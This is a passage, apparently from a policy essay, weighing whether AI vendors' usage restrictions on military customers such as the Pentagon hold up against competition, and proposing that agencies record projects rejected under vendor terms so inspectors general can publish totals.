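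Competitors weaken nearly all of these limits. The likely exceptions are where the vendor has a much better product or its competitors have similar limits. In February, Claude had no competitor on classified networks to weaken its limits, but Anthropic couldn't stop a model once it was deployed. OpenAI says it can block requests, but it now has several competitors on those networks.

A limit could also have deterred customers from attempting the uses it forbade. The Pentagon's determination to remove Anthropic's two bans is only weak evidence that the bans were holding up a particular project, because Michael also objected on principle to a company setting rules for the military, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in the forbidden uses.

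Better evidence would come from inside the customer's organization. An agency could record each project its lawyers rejected, whether they rejected it because of the law or the vendor's terms, and whether the agency later did the same work with another model. An inspector general could publish the totals without describing the secret projects.
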